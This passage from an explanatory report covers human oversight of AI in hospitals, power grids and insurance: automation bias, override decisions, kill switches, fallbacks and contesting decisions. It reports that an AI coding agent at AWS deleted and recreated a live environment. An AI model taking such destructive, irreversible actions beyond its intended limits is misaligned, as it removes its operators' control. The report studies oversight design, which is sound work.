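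Such a trial would have to be much larger. The registration specified 25 doctors in each group to detect a difference of eight points. Researchers would need about 100 in each group to detect a difference of four points between the AI and the colleague.

The patient is worse off under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If doctors trust machines too much, a hospital can try to correct that trust. If wrong information misleads doctors whether it comes from a machine or a person, the hospital would do better to reduce the system's errors or give doctors an independent source to check against.

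Written cases may also be a poor guide to what doctors do in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some physicians saw patients with help from a chatbot called PreA. Researchers could not reliably tell their notes from those of physicians who worked without it, which is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

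### A traffic light for each recommendation

In a follow-up to this trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose. Their June preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports results from 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

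Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from very small to almost as large as the loss in the earlier trial.

It is also unclear which part of the nudge worked. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can change how much doubt a doctor needs before overriding a recommendation, but it can't help her tell which recommendations are wrong. The traffic light can help with that because it adds three more opinions on the case. Much of the benefit may have come from this extra information rather than from correcting a bias.

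If the three models share ChatGPT's error, the light may turn green beside a wrong recommendation and reassure a doctor who was about to question it. A hospital would have to measure how often this happens. It would also need a trial in which fewer than half the recommendations are wrong, because when errors are rare, a light that often turns red by mistake could lead doctors to introduce more errors than they correct.

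*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students did a fictitious diagnostic task with an AI. Students were less likely to adopt the AI's bias when they were warned that it could be wrong. Their mean age was 18.5 and they were not practising doctors, so the result may not carry over to a hospital.

### Explanations can help and mislead

An overseer might judge an output better if she knew the reasons for it, and researchers have tested this repeatedly with skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations modelled on dermatologists' own increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. This is worrying for oversight because people who become more confident without becoming more accurate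 see less reason to check. A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with predictions alone among 76 participants, and that experienced dermatologists gained about as much as the others.

The form of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists given GPT-4's advice, including its errors, were most accurate when it came as a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The other radiologists saw either a single diagnosis with little or no rationale or a ranked list of five with short justifications. With a step-by-step argument, a specialist can look for the step that doesn't fit the scan, which she can't do with a bare answer.

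People without that knowledge have less to check the argument against. In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 and summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. With explanations written by a language model, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors.

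If those two figures are percentage points, the advice and explanation would improve lay people's average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, their average accuracy would rise by nearly ten points. But they would be worse at catching the AI's errors than if they had never seen its advice. An explanation can therefore make sense for a patient who has nobody else to ask but be a bad tool for someone whose job is to catch errors.

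Explanations might also make some overseers object too often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used language models as overseers, argues that a more detailed record of the work gives an overseer more to verify, and that the overseer may treat anything it can't confirm as wrong. A busy engineer might do the same with a 12-page justification for a beam, but that would need testing on engineers.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

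In the skin study, people who saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds also deferred to it more than people who saw it afterwards. The researchers had expected this of lay people but were surprised to find it in physicians too, especially when an explanation came with the recommendation.

This suggests overseers should commit to an answer before they see the system's. But that procedure failed in the heart-sound experiment, where doctors lost confidence in their own first answers. Both results may hold if answering first helps only doctors who are willing to stand by their answers. For now, hospitals have reason to try the procedure, but they should measure whether it helps their own staff catch more errors.

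Doctors may follow an AI system's first impression even when later evidence contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, physicians saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

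| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, if labelled high / low | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, high / low | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Vinas and her co-authors accept that the physicians may have shown the same bias as lay people, or may have sensibly deferred to a classification they had no reason to distrust. Nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

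The second reading is fairly convincing for the first experiment. A typical physician treated about 27 patients labelled high and 17 labelled low. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a recovery gap of 14 points or more about a third of the time, so one physician could hardly rule out a modest real difference.

This explanation works less well for the second experiment. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the treated and untreated patients recovered at about the same rate. Since 70% of untreated patients recovered, the drug could not have raised recovery by more than 30 percentage points, yet physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Deference to the labels might explain why they thought the drug worked better for one group, but not why they missed the evidence that it worked for neither.

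The participants were anonymous members of an online survey platform who said they were doctors, and they had no medical history to consult. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution about applying the results to real clinics.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance in tasks where people were better than the AI, and reduced it where the AI was better.

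Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the review in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. They measured differences in units of standard deviation so they could compare results from different tasks.

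| The combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If performance follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means the better party working alone would beat the combination about 60% of the time.

The newer review also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step. The review pools tasks ranging from diagnosis to creative writing, and counts gains in speed alongside gains in accuracy.

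The reviews also apply a stricter standard than oversight always needs to meet. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: a person can take over when the system reaches its limits, the person can catch the system's errors, or the two together can outperform either one alone. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower average score in exchange for fewer disastrous errors, but an average over hundreds of experiments does not show whether oversight would reduce those errors.

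Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for further experiments, since the studies differed in many other ways. A bridge owner could test the first idea by having a system measure cracks and an engineer decide whether they are dangerous, instead of asking the engineer to approve the system's assessment.

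### Should anyone override a more accurate system?

Some AI systems now do better on diagnostic tests than the doctors who would oversee them. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony of having a system overseen by the people whose imperfections it is meant to overcome.

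Results like these support a simple argument against overriding:

1. The system is right more often than the overseer.
2. When two judges disagree, the one who is right more often is more likely to be right.
3. So the overseer should follow the system whenever they disagree.

Following the more accurate system is a sound default. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis 95% of the time, a doctor does so 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 185 times, and the system will be right in 77% of those. If the doctor overrode the system every time they disagreed, the accuracy of the final diagnoses would fall from 95% to 85%.

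The argument fails if the doctor can recognise a kind of case in which the second premise is false. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are unlike anyone in the training data, and the system is right about only 60% of them. If the doctor is still right about 85% of them, she will be right in 79% of the cases where she and the system disagree. If she overrode the system only for these patients, she would correct 17 errors and introduce four or five new ones, improving the results even though the system is more accurate than she is overall.

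For example, a sepsis model's training data may have included very few pregnant women. Pregnancy normally raises the pulse and the white blood cell count, which can also be signs of infection, so the model might give healthy pregnant women high scores. Midwives who know about this gap have good reason to question such a score, but they can know about it only if the provider has told the hospital who was in the training data.

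Unusual patients can be hard for doctors too. If the doctor were also right about only 60% of the 50 patients, she would be no more likely than the AI to be right when they disagreed, and her overrides would not improve accuracy. In that case she should ask a specialist. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, supports keeping people involved partly because they cope better with cases unlike the training data. In the study, however, people working with the AI usually did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings. When the AI served as a transparent second check, they often did better than the AI alone on the total counts that clinicians use.

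An overseer may also know a fact that is missing from the system's data. Suppose a nurse drew blood from an arm with a drip running into it. The fluid may have diluted the sample, which would make the recorded white cell count, and perhaps the sepsis score, too low. The system's accuracy over thousands of ordinary samples is little reason to trust it on this one. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a repair crew has parked a crane on the bridge can explain a jump in strain that the monitoring system flags as damage.

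Tests on written cases give the model and the physician the same description of the patient. Such tests can show that the model reasons better from that description, but they don't measure the physician's ability to discover at the bedside that it is wrong.

The nurse's knowledge of the drip is much better grounds for an override than a feeling that the child looks well, because it is specific, she can check it, and she can say why the drip would distort the score. Feelings are sometimes right, since an experienced nurse may notice a change in breathing before she can describe it. But if she acts on every feeling, she will override many correct scores. Often she can avoid the choice by taking a new sample from the other arm, if the child can safely wait for the result.

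A hospital can learn which reasons for overriding an AI are reliable by asking nurses to record a short reason for each override, then checking later who was right. Suppose overrides are right nine times in ten when the nurse suspects that a drip diluted the sample, and one time in ten when the reason is that the patient "looks well". The hospital could then tell nurses to override at once if they suspect a diluted sample, but to get a second opinion before overriding a high score because a patient looks well.

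## Stopping a system and taking over

A nurse who overrides one sepsis score leaves the model running for every other patient. If its scores have been wrong all week, the hospital has to do more than that. The table shows four degrees of intervention for a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

| Degree of intervention | Example | What the tool still does |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | A radiologist corrects one patient's report | Reads every other scan |
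| Narrow what the system may do | A committee excludes children's scans | Reads adults' scans |
| Switch to a fallback | Radiologists read all scans without the tool | Runs silently, so that engineers can study the fault |
| Stop | The hospital turns the tool off | Nothing |

A fallback is how staff do the work without the AI system. Different people often control different degrees of intervention. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the report, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends it and informs the vendor. If only the radiologist is on duty at 3 a.m., she can do little more than correct individual reports until morning, unless the hospital has authorised her to go further.

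Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes interventions that temporarily change what an automated system does. The driver of a self-parking car might pause it while children pass, or take the wheel to keep it off tree roots. The car can resume parking afterwards, whereas an emergency stop would end the parking. Herrmann thinks such interventions should be the exception, and that a system which needs constant correction should be reconfigured or replaced.

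He also wants interventions to end automatically, with a clear sign that the system has resumed. This would have helped the analyst who forgot to restart a grid-monitoring tool before the 2003 blackout. But automatic resumption can be dangerous in equipment that stopped because of a broken sensor. Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. A monitoring tool can safely restart on its own, but a person should usually restart a pump or a robot.

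### Acting before the harm arrives

An intervention has to take effect before the harm does. Counting from the moment the fault begins, this means

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *h*

where *n* is the time people need to notice the fault, *u* the time to understand it, *d* the time to decide what to do, and *a* the time to act and for the action to take effect. The harm arrives after time *h*.

Suppose an AI controller at a waterworks starts adding too much chlorine, and the water takes 40 minutes to reach the first house. The operator notices after 15 minutes, when the next sample comes in. She needs ten minutes to rule out a faulty sensor, five to decide and five to close the valve, so she finishes after 35 minutes, with five to spare. But if 35 minutes is only her average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, she will be too late about one time in six.

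The waterworks could take samples more often, or add a holding tank to delay the harm. It could also install a valve that closes automatically above a certain chlorine level. This would remove the need for a quick human response, but someone would have to choose the right level beforehand.

If a system needs a person's approval for each action, the person does not have to rush to stop it, because it does nothing until they agree. This works well for a repair that can wait, but not for a power grid that is already failing.

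### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. AI did not cause the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European grid operators, attributes it to a combination of factors, including power swings, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators.

In the final stage, high voltage made power plants disconnect in a chain reaction. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in the grid and affects its voltage, so losing them raised the voltage further. Operators could lower it with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain people had to switch these on and off manually.

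The timeline combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with the times of the swings from heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

| Time | What happened | Could operators respond? |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltage began to vary significantly | Yes, they had about two hours |
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swung back and forth across the grid | Yes, they reduced exports to France and coupled lines in southern Spain |
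| 12:22–12:32 | Voltage rose | Yes, switching on reactors helped to stabilise it |
| 12:32:57 | Plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada | Hardly |
| 12:33:16–12:33:17 | Plants supplying another 1,655 megawatts disconnected | No |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the European grid | No |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | No |

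The last four rows cover 24 seconds, so an operator who needed only ten seconds for each of the four steps would have been too late.

The measures operators took in the earlier phases calmed the swings but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Power Magazine reports that operators did not have time to make and process the decisions needed to reconnect reactors.

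Automatic switching might have helped, but it may not have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for power plants that failed to regulate voltage continuously. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the plants, but the investigation also found that some conventional plants had not met their voltage-control requirements and that renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage.

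When no person can act in time, people have to decide beforehand which measurement will trigger an automatic response, what that response will be and when operators will get control back. They also have to match the response to the failure. Spain and Portugal had automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. According to pv magazine, it activated between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22 but could not prevent the grid from collapsing. ENTSO-E attributes the collapse to excessive voltage and recommends updating the automatic defences to deal with fast voltage changes.

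The trigger can be more sensitive when a mistaken response does little harm. Someone can switch off an unnecessary reactor a few minutes later, but cutting off a town's power can do irreversible harm. If an AI system controlled the equipment, its owner might therefore let it switch reactors without approval but reserve large power cuts for a simpler, well-tested safety system.

People can also give themselves more time by running the grid further from its limits. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. The permitted operating voltage went up to 435, so the margin was five kilovolts at most. According to Enlit World, the panel's recommendations include keeping enough reserves for rapid voltage changes and setting alarms accordingly.

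### When turning it off is dangerous

Turning everything off does not always leave a system in the safe state that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for.

| AI system | If it simply stops | A safer arrangement | How long this is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reads brain scans | Urgent scans may wait in the queue | Doctors mark urgent scans themselves | As long as there are enough radiologists |
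| Ventilator controller | A patient who cannot breathe alone may die within minutes, if the ventilator stops too | The ventilator keeps to settings chosen by a doctor and sounds an alarm | Until the patient's condition changes |
| Grid controller | Supply and demand may drift apart | Conventional automatic control takes over, with operators watching | As long as staff and ordinary software can cope |

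Even the scan reader can be dangerous to turn off if a hospital depends on it to find urgent cases. Suppose 24 scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read. The tool moves a patient with a bleed to the front of the queue. If it is turned off and the hospital has no other way to mark urgent cases, that patient waits an hour on average before a radiologist opens the scan.

The ventilator example shows why the AI controller should be separate from the machine it adjusts, so that staff can stop the controller while the ventilator keeps running. Keeping the controller's last settings is a poor choice if those settings were the problem, so a doctor should choose backup settings in advance.

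An entire power grid cannot be shut down without causing harm. Meyer-Tien reports that restoring supply after the Iberian blackout took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

### A backup that failed in 20 seconds

On 28 August 2023, the non-AI software that processed flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, stopped working. An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed two points with the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. The software could not work out the British part of the route, so it stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid giving controllers wrong data.

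The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. Both systems had failed within 20 seconds. FirstEnergy's second server had also shared the fault of the first in 2003.

Staff then entered flight plans by hand, at up to about 60 an hour instead of several hundred. Controllers could still direct aircraft already in the air, so the fallback was safe, but NATS had to restrict traffic severely. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancelled flights.

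NATS had some time to prevent this because the wider system held four hours of flight data, but restoring automatic processing took about six hours. The review found that a senior engineer needed about an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart he could not do remotely, and that staff waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help. Calling the manufacturer earlier and having an engineer on site might have helped more than a faster computer.

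The deployer of any AI system can estimate how quickly a backlog will grow if staff have to take over. If 400 cases arrive every hour and staff can handle 60 by hand, 1,360 will be waiting after four hours. The deployer therefore needs to choose in advance which cases staff will handle first. It also needs to have staff practise working by hand, because they may lose the skill if they rarely use it.

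### The CISA guidance for infrastructure operators

In a December 2025 guide, CISA and its partner agencies ask infrastructure operators to plan for these problems before connecting AI to physical equipment. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI system changes the instructions that control equipment, operators should create points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor could trigger this intervention.

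CISA wants any process that uses AI to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum safe level of accuracy for the AI. Their existing safety and emergency procedures should also cover how the AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

CISA also advises buyers to specify in their contracts when they can disable AI features, to keep control of that decision, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. Such a product would help a waterworks that loses its internet connection during a flood. CISA adds in its guide that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

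The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to choose the thresholds and response times, which is reasonable because a dam and a power line can fail at very different speeds. But an operator could follow the guide and still set the human decision point too late. A useful addition would be for operators to write down *h* for each serious fault, then time how long staff take to respond in a drill.

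### Kill switches in hospitals

In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that Parkview Health and other American organisations have started to plan how to turn an AI tool off before they start using it. UCHealth, in Colorado, has a kill switch that can immediately stop the AI agents that do its administrative work, and it does not let these agents order treatments.

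An on-off switch may be too crude, because AI tools can fail gradually. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush in Chicago, says hospitals need front-line staff to stay alert and report when a tool goes wrong. Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore in New York adds that health systems are much better at adopting technology than at retiring it. If a hospital's AI tools use each other's outputs, turning one off may break another.

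A shutdown procedure for a sepsis model might let the senior nurse turn off alerts on her ward, and a duty manager turn off the model everywhere. The software should then remove the last scores from the screen, since nurses might otherwise rely on an outdated low score. Nurses would go back to checking patients' pulse, temperature and breathing on a fixed schedule. Somebody would also have to find the patients the model had scored wrongly before the shutdown, because turning it off does not undo decisions staff have already made.

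Staff also need information they can still reach after the shutdown. Parkview Health (2025) bought a cloud copy of its patient records that clinicians can use when most of its other systems are down. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, the copy is in an independent environment and clinicians can open it on a smartphone over the mobile network. At least for an outage or a cyberattack, this is a much better backup than a second machine with the same fault. But the copy updates in near real time, so any errors an AI tool wrote into the main record could soon appear there too.

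Hospitals may also lose an AI tool because someone else turns it off. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 to ensure developers can throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that the bill has stalled and would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work overnight. A hospital that uses an AI model for urgent work needs a fallback whether or not the bill passes, because providers can also have ordinary outages.

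### AI agents and actions that nobody can undo

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and restarting the service. It can do this before anyone reads the first message about it. Its permissions therefore matter a great deal, because they can prevent it from deleting a database, for example, even if it badly misjudges the problem.

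Many organisations set permissions by how sensitive the data are. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals should also consider what damage an agent could do, and set its access by whether they can reverse its actions. An agent that manages the operating theatre's timetable handles less sensitive data than one that reads psychiatric notes, but it could cancel a week of surgery, while the agent reading notes changes nothing.

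Reversibility is a good basis for deciding what an agent may do, but permissions should also reflect how sensitive the information is. If an agent that reads psychiatric notes sends them to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure. An action can also become irreversible with time. A hospital can restore a cancelled appointment the same afternoon, but not after the patient has missed it.

Requiring approval only before irreversible steps gives the overseer more time for each one. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, five of them irreversible, and an engineer has 20 minutes to check them. She has six seconds per step if she must approve all 200, but four minutes per step if she approves only the irreversible ones. The scheme depends on classifying the steps correctly, and the agent should not classify its own steps.

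Organisations can also make more actions reversible, so that even slow oversight can work. For example, if a system holds every deleted file for 30 days before erasing it, an engineer has that long to notice a mistaken deletion.

### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations. Its sources inside the company said engineers had let Amazon's agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper also reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

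Amazon disputed the emphasis, saying that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident involving AI had affected AWS.

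The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible. Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but the agent may still have contributed, because an engineer doing the work by hand might have chosen a smaller repair. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without the logs. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy on either account.

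No essential service failed, and customers could presumably wait to see their bills. A hospital that gave an agent the same freedom over its medication records would take a much greater risk.

### Would the two frameworks have caught these failures?

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for successful intervention. Oversight capability means that the overseers can act, which includes having the authority, skill, willingness and understanding to do so, and coordinating with each other. Intervention feasibility means that an action is available and would address the risk in the current situation, given its cost, effort and urgency. For example, overseers might be capable of stopping a system, but intervention might not be feasible because the stop button is in a locked room.

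These questions would probably have exposed the weaknesses in NATS's recovery. Asking how an engineer would restart the system on a bank holiday would have revealed that the engineer had to travel to the site. The questions would not have revealed the fault with the two DVL codes. NATS said the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting such a case.

Manual switching of Spain's reactors clearly fails the feasibility test, because it is too slow to stop a collapse that takes seconds. But applying the test in advance required someone to think of that kind of collapse, and ENTSO-E describes this blackout as the first of its kind in Europe. Planners could still have asked how operators would respond if voltage rose faster than they could switch reactors, without knowing what would cause the rise.

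The problem in the AWS case is harder to catch with a written assessment. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for organisations to record how independently an AI system can act. According to Amazon, the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, so a form filled in beforehand could have recorded the intended limits instead of the real ones. A better check would be to tell the agent to delete a harmless test environment and see whether the system stops it.

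Herrmann's approach is most useful for the air traffic failure. One intervention he describes is rejecting a single case while the system continues with the others. If the software had set the one confusing plan aside for a person to examine, the rest of that day's plans could have gone through. His approach also covers interventions that affect several connected processes, where users need to know the side effects, as the Spanish operators did when they calmed the swings. It offers much less for the last 24 seconds, when nobody would have had time to use even a perfect screen.

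Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that this revealed risks people might otherwise have overlooked. In the hiring case, two overseers might each have left a problem for the other to handle. Because a framework is easy to fit to failures whose causes are already known, a stronger test would give the template to only some teams, have all the teams assess systems with hidden faults, and count how many faults each team finds.

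## How the people affected can contest a decision

Overseers who stop a faulty system protect future patients, but they may never find out which earlier patients it harmed. Those patients are sometimes the first to know that the system was wrong. For example, a woman whose insurer stops paying for her nursing home may know that she still can't climb her stairs, even if a model predicted that she would have recovered.

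Contestation is a challenge that can change a decision. Explanation means telling the affected person the reasons for the decision, and an insurer can explain a refusal clearly and still refuse. Only the overseer can make an override, but contestation can lead to one, as when a patient appeals a refusal and a second doctor reverses it. If the insurer's doctor rejects the model's prediction before anyone tells the patient, he has overridden an output and she has nothing to contest.

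### What a challenge needs

| What the person needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice that an AI system took part | She blames her own doctor and never asks about the system |
| Reasons specific enough to dispute | "Not medically necessary" gives her nothing to correct, but "can walk 50 metres unaided" does |
| The record as it stood at the time | The deployer defends an old decision with newer data or a newer model |
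| A reviewer who can change the result | The reviewer repeats the recommendation or passes the complaint on |
| An answer before the harm is done | She wins after she has gone home and fallen |

Patients can hardly dispute the data behind a refused claim if the insurer hasn't kept them. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, argues that most insurers can show that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation that person had. If an insurer refuses a claim in March and changes its rules in June, a reviewer in July may judge the claim by different rules from those used to refuse it. Knight wants insurers to keep dated versions of everything that goes into a decision. Her article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem.

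Several of these needs also appear in the EDPS's checklist for EU institutions. The checklist covers appeal mechanisms, decision logs and operators' authority to override the system, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

### The nH Predict lawsuits

The tool nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient who has left hospital with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of further care she will need. UnitedHealth has used it in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare is the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability.

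According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, claiming that the company had let an AI tool replace doctors. UnitedHealthcare told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that staff use the tool to suggest and plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

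HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, also reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload rather than to each stay, staff would have more room for exceptions, but they would still have a reason to resist new facts from a patient's own doctor.

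In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but he allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, in which the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate, but proving it might not be enough if doctors really made the decisions.

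In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) lets the company withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. Patients could have used such documents when they first appealed, but their lawyers were still seeking them in court more than three years after Lokken's coverage ended. UnitedHealth then asked for another month, partly because some of the records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

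No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promises. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly every allegation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, with the case expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September the court moved one deadline by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to the others, so the trial may come later. In a similar suit against the insurer Humana, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set a 15 October 2026 deadline for the same request and gave Humana until January 2027 to respond.

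One plaintiff, William Hull, died while the case was pending. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace him with the executors of his estate.

Medicare does have a much faster route. A Medicare Advantage plan must normally give two days' notice before it stops paying for a nursing home, and the patient can then get a decision from an independent reviewer within days. But the plaintiffs describe repeated denials, so a patient who wins may soon have to appeal again. *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025) reports that they also allege UnitedHealth approves any appeal that reaches the late stages. UnitedHealth had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not completed the appeals process. If the allegation is true, patients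 who persist get their care, but nobody completes the process, so UnitedHealth's argument would keep the practice out of court.

### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the complaint, which alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It covers only the few patients who appealed, who may be quite unlike the rest.

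HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. That works out to about 384,000 appeals, at least 307,000 reversals and about 2.8 million unchallenged denials.

Given the appeal figures, the share of all denials that were wrong could have been anywhere from about 10%, if all the unchallenged denials were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. The table shows two imaginary insurers with identical appeal figures, assuming that the reviewers are always right.

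| Per 1,000 denials | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 96 (48%) | 96 (12%) |
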